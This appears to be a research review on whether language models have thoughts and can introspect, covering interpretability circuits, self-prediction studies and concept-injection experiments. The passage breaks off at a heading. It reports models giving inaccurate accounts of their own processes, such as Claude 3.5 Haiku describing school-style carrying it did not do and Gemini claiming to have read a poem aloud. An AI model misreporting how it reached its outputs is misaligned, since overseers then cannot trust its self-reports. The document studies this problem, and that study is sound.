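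Researchers could test whether a direction represents belief or truth in the story by changing it while the model answers questions inside and outside the story. If it represents belief, the change should affect the factual answers but mostly not the plot. If it represents truth in the story, the reverse should happen.

The model trained on Othello is one of the clearest examples of a network that represents propositions, such as "this square holds one of my discs". Chalmers counts these states as propositional attitudes. But they reveal little about how to tell one attitude from another, because the model uses its representation of the board only to find legal moves and never has to believe the board is in one state while imagining it in another.

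### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz approach the question through understanding, which they take to be the grasping of connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and match each to a structure researchers have found in models.

| Tier | Structure in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that connects different appearances of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures |
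| State of the world | Factual links between features, or a state that the model updates | "Marie Curie was a physicist"; the Othello board |
| Principled | A circuit that works out a whole class of answers | Modular addition |

The middle tier is the closest to thinking that something is so, but it includes both stored and active representations. The link between Marie Curie and physics is stored in the model's weights even while the model is writing a recipe. Chalmers calls an attitude of this sort dispositional, as when a sleeping person believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active at a particular time, and in a neural network it would be in the activations. The model's representation of the Othello board is occurrent, since the model updates it after each move.

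Negation is hard to explain if facts are links between features. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a model can represent that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Los Angeles by reducing the activation of a Los Angeles feature. But the feature would also be inactive if the model had never considered Los Angeles, so low activation alone doesn't distinguish denying a claim from having no thoughts about it.

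The main example for the highest tier is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers, wrapping round to zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to add by rotating points on circles, much as larger models may do with days of the week. A penalty on large weights then gradually removed the memorised answers.

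This is good evidence that the model had learned a general method, but not that it had any thought *about* the method. A pocket calculator follows the rules of addition without representing them. Principled understanding, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, can therefore exist without a state that represents the principle.

Researchers warn that models rarely rely on one mechanism at a time. One circuit correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument with an implausible premise, such as "all vegetation is an institution". There may then be no single answer to whether the model thinks the argument is valid, because one part of the network supports accepting it, another supports rejecting it, and the output shows only which was stronger.

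### Is "thought" only a useful gloss?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that models have thoughts. A model calculates every output from its input and weights, so in principle someone could predict everything it does without mentioning beliefs or representations. On this deflationary view, "Haiku was thinking about Texas" is convenient shorthand, like saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer. Harding leaves open the possibility that all talk of models representing language is misleading in this way.

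A stronger version of the objection is that models only predict the next word from surface statistics, so they can't have anything like beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing, but they also came to track the truth. The Othello model is also evidence against this version, because it made legal moves in games with an opening that its developers had removed from the training data. Those games were about a quarter of all possible games.

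These points don't refute the milder view, which makes no claim about surface statistics. Chalmers answers it by arguing that a purely numerical explanation would be too complicated for a person to follow, wouldn't give the system's reasons, and would miss patterns that many different calculations share. Chalmers also thinks several explanations of the same behaviour can be correct at once, and that the numerical one will often predict better. For people who object to the word "belief", Chalmers proposes broader notions of goals and models of the world that don't require a mind and that even a thermostat could have.

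With that concession, the two sides differ less about language models than about the word "thought". The shorthand is useful to a deflationist only if it is accurate. "Haiku was thinking about Texas" implied that replacing the Texas features with California ones would produce "Sacramento", which could have turned out to be false. "Haiku believes that Dallas is in Texas" implies much more. The same state should guide Haiku's answers when the question is reworded or contains a "not", and it should remain present without controlling the plot when Haiku writes a story in which Dallas is in Oklahoma.

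## What it would mean for a model to represent its own states

Researchers can test whether Haiku was thinking about Texas by looking inside the model. Nothing in the Dallas circuit establishes that Haiku also knew it was thinking about Texas. The Texas features represent a place. To represent its own thought, Haiku would need a metarepresentation, which is another state that represents those features, or what they are doing, as something going on in the model.

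### Five claims about Texas

Several lesser abilities are easy to mistake for metarepresentation. Suppose Haiku has just completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

- **It has a state.** Its Texas features are active.
- **It uses the state.** Its answer depends on those features, as the swap with California showed.
- **It can predict its own behaviour.** Asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it says "u". It could do this by working out "Austin" and picking a letter, without representing anything about how it got there.
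- **It can describe itself from general knowledge.** Asked how it found the answer, it says that it first worked out which state Dallas is in. This happens to be right, but anyone who knows some geography would guess the same, and Haiku could say it even if it had memorised the answer.
- **It has a state about the first state.** Something in the network registers that the Texas features are active, and later layers use this as information about the model.

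Researchers have shown only the first two for this prompt. To distinguish the last two, they could activate the California features again and ask Haiku which state it had in mind. If Haiku relied on general knowledge, it would answer Texas, because Dallas is there. If it answered California, its report would depend on the altered features. But those features might just make the word "California" more likely, so even this answer would not establish a metarepresentation.

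### Four conditions for a report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims knowledge it does not have. |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different. | A model calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. |
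| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. | A model notices its own strange replies and infers that someone has jailbroken it. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before or while describing it. | A model says "love" only because something pushes it towards that word. |

In the last case, a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make the word "love" more likely. The answer begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the next word is "love". The report is true, depends on the stimulated neurons, and doesn't rely on earlier text. But the model had not recognised anything about its own state until it finished the sentence.

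Lindsey gets around this problem by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards "love" does not obviously make it more likely to answer "yes", so a model that answers "yes" only when pushed has probably registered something about the push, if only that it was out of place. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and concedes that the experiments do not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

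Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think such evidence leaves the main question open. Suppose adding a vector makes an activation unusually long, and a feature for long activations directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The model's reports could be very reliable even though the feature works just like one that detects French. Every transformer layer takes the model's internal states as input, so responding to a state cannot be enough to represent it as a state. In their programming analogy, an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

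They have no decisive test for metarepresentation but suggest what would make it more plausible. A state that represents "someone has altered my activations" should respond to alterations that leave the activations' length unchanged, but not to activations that are long for other reasons. The model should also use that state for something besides reporting the alteration, such as giving a more cautious answer.

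### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Failures of the accuracy condition are easiest to see when researchers know what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues studied such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.

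The other path finds the last digit. Because 59 ends in 9, it activates a feature for adding a number that ends in 9. That feature feeds a "lookup table" feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

Together, the two results give 95, which ends in 5 and is 3 away from 92. The next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away.

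The lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 + 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They then asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in conversation and, after it answered 95, asked how it got the answer. Haiku described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced how Haiku produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

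The explanation is right that 6 and 9 were combined, but the lookup feature supplies only the final 5. The graph contains no step that carries a 1 and adds it to 3 and 5, and the explanation leaves out the estimate. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so Haiku might do some carrying that the graph misses, but the explanation would still not be a good account of the paths the graph does show.

The explanation probably fails the grounding condition too. A model that had memorised "36 + 59 = 95" would probably give the same explanation, though nobody tested this by altering the circuit and asking again. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku's explanation doesn't match its circuit because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it developed the circuit for adding during training without anyone describing that circuit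 to it.

### Reading one's own output

The internality condition is more controversial. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects the two. That process may run through the model's own output. This fits the view of some philosophers that people work out their own mental states in much the same way as they work out other people's.

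Even the thin definition excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The output listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. They conclude that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

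Their example of a report that qualifies is about the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The system divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% at 1.5. The network does not receive the temperature as input, but a high temperature tends to make its text more erratic. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. When the judgment is correct, the temperature has caused it through its effect on the sentence.

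Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this resembles taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but this isn't introspection, because anyone could read the same thermometer. Introspection, on their view, requires privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually notice without observing their own behaviour.

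Song and colleagues therefore require the process behind a report to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of compute or less. They also repeated the temperature task with four newer models, varying both the temperature and the instructions. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

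With accuracy that low, the models did not reliably meet the thin definition either, so the case for the thick definition rests more on the thermometer example than on the experiments. Under the thick definition, a model could also stop introspecting because researchers had invented a probe that needs less computation, even though nothing inside the model had changed. That would be strange in a theory of the mind, but it makes more sense for Song and colleagues' practical purpose, which is to decide when asking a model provides something that an outside evaluator cannot.

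A model's success at predicting its own activations is weaker evidence that it represents them if a predictor without access to those activations does as well. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences labelled according to its own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences, which suggested that it had access to its internal states. But Singh and colleagues found that simple probes given only the input token vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted one set of these labels at least as well as the model did. When they removed the connection between another set of labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

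### A correct report by the wrong route

The usual test for grounding is to change a state and check whether the report changes with it. But Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an intervention can alter the state and also produce a correct report by a route that doesn't depend on the state, which they call causal bypassing.

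Suppose researchers add a hint to a question, and the model follows the hint and says that it did. The model may have represented the hint's influence on its answer. Or it may mention the hint because the hint is in the prompt, and would have done so even if the hint had not affected its answer.

Training can have the same double effect. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as refrigerators and holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Five randomly chosen weights set how much each person cared about each attribute of a product. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much it weighted each attribute. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights actually driving its choices.

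This result is impressive because the model could not have guessed random weights from common sense and could not look back at its earlier choices. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. However, the training examples may have taught GPT-4o to choose in a certain way and, separately, stored the fact that it cares a lot about price. Its report would then come from the stored fact and not from the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

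When Morris and Plunkett wrote their post, they thought that only Lindsey's method of injecting a concept into a model's activations avoided the problem. A vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with injections, so it is hard to see how it could directly cause a model to report one.

A commenter replied that an injected vector might incline a model to bring up a concept, and that the model might say "yes" when asked whether it notices anything because it can then mention the concept. The commenter compared this to a playwright who will win $1,000 for working "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything, and the playwright has the patient say yes so that the next line can mention an aardvark. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that noticed nothing could talk about any concept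 it liked, which removed this reason for saying yes. The results were similar. The commenter accepted this as decent evidence but still wanted more experiments.

### Predicting one's own answers

Another approach tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can, without altering the model's states. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models, for example, what the second character of their answer would be if they had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would answer "Fuji" should say "u". The models could not write out any reasoning first.

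Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
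|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone cannot explain the gap. More data did not close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The self-trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were. If a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked to name an animal, then it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

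In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not merely memorised facts about how it used to behave.

The advantage disappeared on other tasks. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

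Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation: they compute "Fuji" internally and then find its second letter. This would explain the failures on long answers, which a model can't produce in a single forward pass. It would also mean, as Singh and colleagues point out, that the model has privileged access without metarepresentation. "Fuji" is a thought about a mountain, and finding its second letter doesn't require a thought about that thought.

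### Judging grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubted that Binder and colleagues had chosen the right comparison. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and some of these differences might help each model predict its own answers better than the other model can. A better comparison would use a model nearly identical to the one being predicted, since it might predict that model's answers very well just by being similar to it.

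They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. Some of the models were near-twins that differed only in their random starting point. For a pair S₁ and S₂, a model's direct preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. If it considers S₁ four times as likely as S₂, the difference is 1.39. The researchers also asked each model questions such as which was the better English sentence, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If models introspect, a model's answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow its twin's.

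The models did well by both measures, but on the pairs on which they differed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than the other model's. The same was true when models chose between two possible next words, even in random sequences of words, where there was no correct answer to agree on.

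This is good evidence that asking a model about grammar doesn't reveal the probabilities it uses when it writes. It is weaker evidence that models can't introspect, because the questions are about English, not the model. A model that answered from its knowledge of grammar would be doing what it was asked. Binder and colleagues, by contrast, asked their models about themselves and trained them to answer such questions.

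Newer work offers more support for self-knowledge in models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests meant to separate self-knowledge from inferences an outsider could make. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without being trained for it, though how well they do varies between models and tasks. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

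### Learning to talk about an inner life

The way models are trained gives a general reason to distrust their descriptions of themselves. Most of the training consists of predicting text that people wrote. To predict how a novelist will describe jealousy, or how a schoolchild will explain a sum, a model needs information about novelists and schoolchildren. Examining its own activations would help little, because they work differently from a person's brain. Later training rewards answers that people approve of, but those people usually can't tell whether a description of the model's inner workings is true. On this view, training teaches only the language of introspection, and we would expect claims like Gemini's that it read its poem aloud and Haiku's that it carried the 1.

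The argument does not show that introspection is impossible. As Comșa and Shanahan note, a model that can imitate introspection may also be capable of it. Some training also rewards knowledge that human text can't supply. For example, to decline the right questions, a model has to track its own knowledge, which differs from a typical writer's. Haiku's circuit for familiar names roughly does this, though it could do so without any state that represents Haiku's knowledge as such.

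There is also some evidence that later training matters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injected concepts best when acting as the assistant that this training produces. They conclude that the later training, rather than the original training on text, largely brings out the ability. Nobody had written a description of GPT-4o's changed behaviour, so the model could not have copied its predictions of that behaviour from one.

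The sceptic can accept all of this and still be right to doubt most of what models say about themselves. Some of the best evidence for self-knowledge comes from short answers, such as a single letter or a number for each attribute, while the clearest failures are fluent accounts of how the model wrote a poem or did a sum. A teacher would mark Haiku's invented explanation as correct. People also often invent explanations for their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

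## Asking a model about a concept placed in its activations

A model's report about an ordinary state is hard to grade because nobody knows in advance what a correct report would be. Concept injection avoids this problem by putting a known state into the model and then asking the model about it. Lindsey introduced the test in 2025 with Claude models, and other researchers have since repeated it on models with public weights.

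### How the test works

The injected vector is a difference of activations. To make one for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activation h at one layer, at the last token before the answer. Subtracting the average for the same prompt with other words gives

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Whatever the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, cancels out, so v mostly represents bread. A trial then goes as follows:

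1. In the prompt, the researcher explains that some trials will include an injected "thought" and others will not.
2. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
3. In an injection trial, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer. In a control trial, the text is the same but the researcher adds nothing.
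4. Another language model grades the answer.

Suppose a model answers yes in 40 of 100 injection trials, names the right concept in 15 of those 40, and answers yes in 5 of 100 control trials. Its detection rate is 40%, its rate of correct identification is 15% and its false positive rate is 5%. The detection rate is evidence that the model detects injections only if it exceeds the false positive rate, because a model that answered yes in 40% of all trials would also have a detection rate of 40% without detecting anything.

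Detecting an injected concept is harder to explain than naming it. A steering vector for bread makes a model talk about bread, so a model that has already said it detects an injected concept can be expected to name bread. Why it says it detects one is less obvious, because nothing in the vector has to do with injections. For the same reason, detection largely avoids the problem of causal bypassing.

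### One success in five

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. They were the most capable models in the study, which predates the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

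The rule about order excludes cases where the model learns about the injection from its own words. In one such trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

Most trials failed. Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, while strong ones dominated it. With "vegetables" injected at high strength, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". In another trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

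The successful answers also contain details that no one can check. For instance, Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense". The experiment supports the model's report of an injection and its name for the concept, but the model may have made up the rest.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, a general shift towards "yes" accounts for the whole effect, since the model's answers shift just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

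Opus 4.1 also did much worse when the prompt did not mention injections. It answered yes to "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers showed any sign of the injected concept.

### Recalling an earlier state

Lindsey also tested whether models can report states from earlier in a text by injecting a concept only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. Lindsey then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models did well above chance on both tasks, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because different attention heads could retrieve the two kinds of information, but it does show that a question about "thoughts" can direct the model to the injected concept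 rather than the sentence.

The other experiment begins without any injection. Users can often prefill a model's reply, which means writing its first words. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

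When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled reply, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the reply did not have this effect. The model must therefore use its earlier activations, and not only the text, to decide whether it meant to say the word. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word that appeared with the word the model was about to produce.

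It is less clear that the earlier activations represent an intention. The injection may make the sentence seem partly about bread, in which case "bread" would be a reasonable answer. Either way, the model's judgment depends on an earlier state that the text doesn't show. In this experiment, injection worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through the network and had no effect at the layer that had worked best for detection, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

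### A preference for apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test on two large open models with 821 concepts.

| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of correct naming | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

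These rates leave out incoherent answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 20%.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it usually said "apple", which made up 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses (74.8%). "Apple" seems to be a default word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word" without any injection. Llama has no such default, yet "apple" was also its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and nobody knows why. The remaining wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

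Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that if the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept.

That argument is weaker than it looks because the grader was told to accept related words. It counted "cold" as correct when the concept was "snow", so the guesses it marked wrong were bound to be mostly unrelated. But even with these near misses included, the model's rate of correct answers never exceeded 13.9%, so its answers contained little information about the concept.

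Three further experiments separate detection from naming more directly:

- In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread." At layer 35, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. Neither model gave any false positives, although the odd reply was in plain view.
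- When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed. With injections at later layers, however, it mentioned the concept much less often.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Its correct ones came later, after about 15 words with injections at layer 20 and about 43 words with injections at layer 35.

All of this fits a simple account in which the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses the concept. It guesses a default word unless the vector has had time to steer the answer towards the right one, as in ordinary steering.

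### Hands, cows and other models

Some of the yes answers have nothing to do with detection. Lederman and Mahowald kept the form of the original prompt, in which half the trials are real and half are controls, but asked about other things. When they injected a concept at layer 30 at the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

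In the tested layers, these rates stayed below the rate at which Qwen reported injected thoughts, so detection probably accounts for some of the difference. The usual check would have missed the problem, because injections had little effect on Qwen's answers to most plain factual questions. The prompt's form seems to make Qwen more willing to agree with strange claims about experiments.

In another control, they showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment run on a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection, while injecting a concept into Qwen. With injections at many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when the question was about itself. With injections at early layers, it answered yes much less often. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state.

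They have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The transcript made the prompt much longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long transcript, its yes answers also became rare at early layers. A short prompt about another model still often produced fewer yes answers than a short prompt about Qwen, but the results depended too much on wording for them to draw a firm conclusion.

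### Information about the concept

The best evidence against a purely content-agnostic mechanism comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that almost never reports an injection by default. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector during a first exchange with fixed wording, then turned the injection off before asking the model about it. The only remaining trace of the concept was in the attention keys and values that the model had stored for the first exchange.

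They measured the probability of "yes" directly. With a plain prompt, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explains how a transformer can use its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

To test identification, they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, asked which one they had injected, and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. A signal that was the same for every concept would provide 0 bits, and singling out one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates. The document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is like narrowing nine candidates to about six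 without the document and to a little over four with it.

The results varied across concepts and models. The most informative of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model picked out "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen so much lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

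These findings conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's less than they seem to. Choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept unaided, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to read the choice just before the end of the network, where the signal is strongest. They accept Lederman and Mahowald's main reply, that information about a concept can persist without the model recognising it.

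The disagreement is about whether detection uses the information about the concept. If it does, prompts that improve identification should also improve detection. Across the 24 prompts, the two were correlated in the 32B model (0.68), but the researchers found no significant correlation in two larger models. Even in the 32B model, the prompt that produced the best identification left detection no better than chance. This suggests that the mechanisms are largely separate, although "content-agnostic" is too strong if it means that the model has lost the information about the concept.

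### The circuit behind the "yes"

Macar and colleagues looked for the detection mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and used transcoders to divide the MLPs' activity into features. They found two groups of features that matter for detection.

Gate features promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. The most important one is in layer 45.

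Evidence features come earlier, mostly just after the injection, and inhibit the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injected vector grows in a particular direction. Some match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others are more general and respond to things like interjections in informal text.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a gate has an activation of 10 without an injection, and the model outputs "No" whenever the gate is above 6. If an injection activates 100 evidence features and each lowers the gate by 0.05, the gate falls to 5 and the model can output "Yes". Switching off ten of these features would raise the gate only to 5.5, which is still below 6, so the model could still output "Yes". A different concept could activate a different hundred features and have the same effect.

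The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. Disabling a small set of the strongest evidence features barely reduced detection. When Macar and colleagues disabled all the evidence features they had found for the main gate, its activation roughly doubled for the six concepts they examined. This arrangement is another suppressed default, like the one that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person.

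They also "ablated" the gates, which here means resetting each gate to the value it has without an injection. That value is high, so the reset restores the default "No", whereas removing the gates should make "Yes" more likely. Resetting the top-ranked gates cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse experiment, they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, and the model falsely reported one up to 25.1% of the time.

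The gates matter less for naming the concept than for detecting it. When the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injections at middle layers and naming with injections at late layers, which also suggests separate mechanisms.

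A single direction that favours "yes" can't explain all of the model's reports of injected concepts. If it did, reversing a vector would reverse its effect. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, first one way round and then the other. In 23.3% of the pairs, both versions led the model to report an injection. However, one direction did explain a substantial part of the difference between concepts.

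The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Macar and colleagues traced it in one model, using transcoders that only approximate its MLPs, and found no attention head critical for detection.

Attention heads matter more when a model has to report where an injection occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten words, or at none, and asked three smaller models for the position. In each model, a group of 32 heads influenced whether it reported any position, and one or two later heads influenced which one. The researchers then took the 32 heads' outputs from a run with the injection at one word, took the later heads' outputs from a run with the injection at another, and copied both into the model. The models named the injection position from the later heads' run in about 38–40% of trials and the position from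 the 32 heads' run in 3–5%. These figures may be inflated, because the researchers used only the concepts each model had located best in earlier trials.

### What training adds

Models that have only learned to predict text do badly at detecting injected concepts. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials, so its answers didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. Lindsey likewise found no base model whose correct reports exceeded its false positives.

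Macar and colleagues compared published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training to find when the model becomes able to detect concepts placed in its activations with few false positives. The version fine-tuned on examples of good answers after pretraining still gave many false positives. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The version from this stage was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate.

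They then trained the fine-tuned version further in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Difference |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| More fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Discrimination therefore seems to depend much more on the contrast between better and worse answers than on their subject, since training on any one of the data's subject areas improved it to some extent. The researchers don't know why learning to prefer some answers to others would teach a model to report changes to its activations.

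Later training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides part of their ability to detect a concept placed in their activations. In trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B said they detected nothing, Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" far more than in control trials, but that this preference weakened in the last layers.

A base model can do much better when it doesn't have to decide whether an injection occurred. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and asked which one they had altered. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the first layer and 37.7% when it was a few layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Preference training may therefore be necessary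 for a model to report reliably whether an injection occurred, but not for every kind of report about an injection.

This success is less impressive than it sounds because the location is easy to read from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still no better than guesses, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe found it 37.2% of the time. A large change leaves a trace that attention carries to later positions, whether or not the network has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can report such a trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

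### Thought or anomaly?

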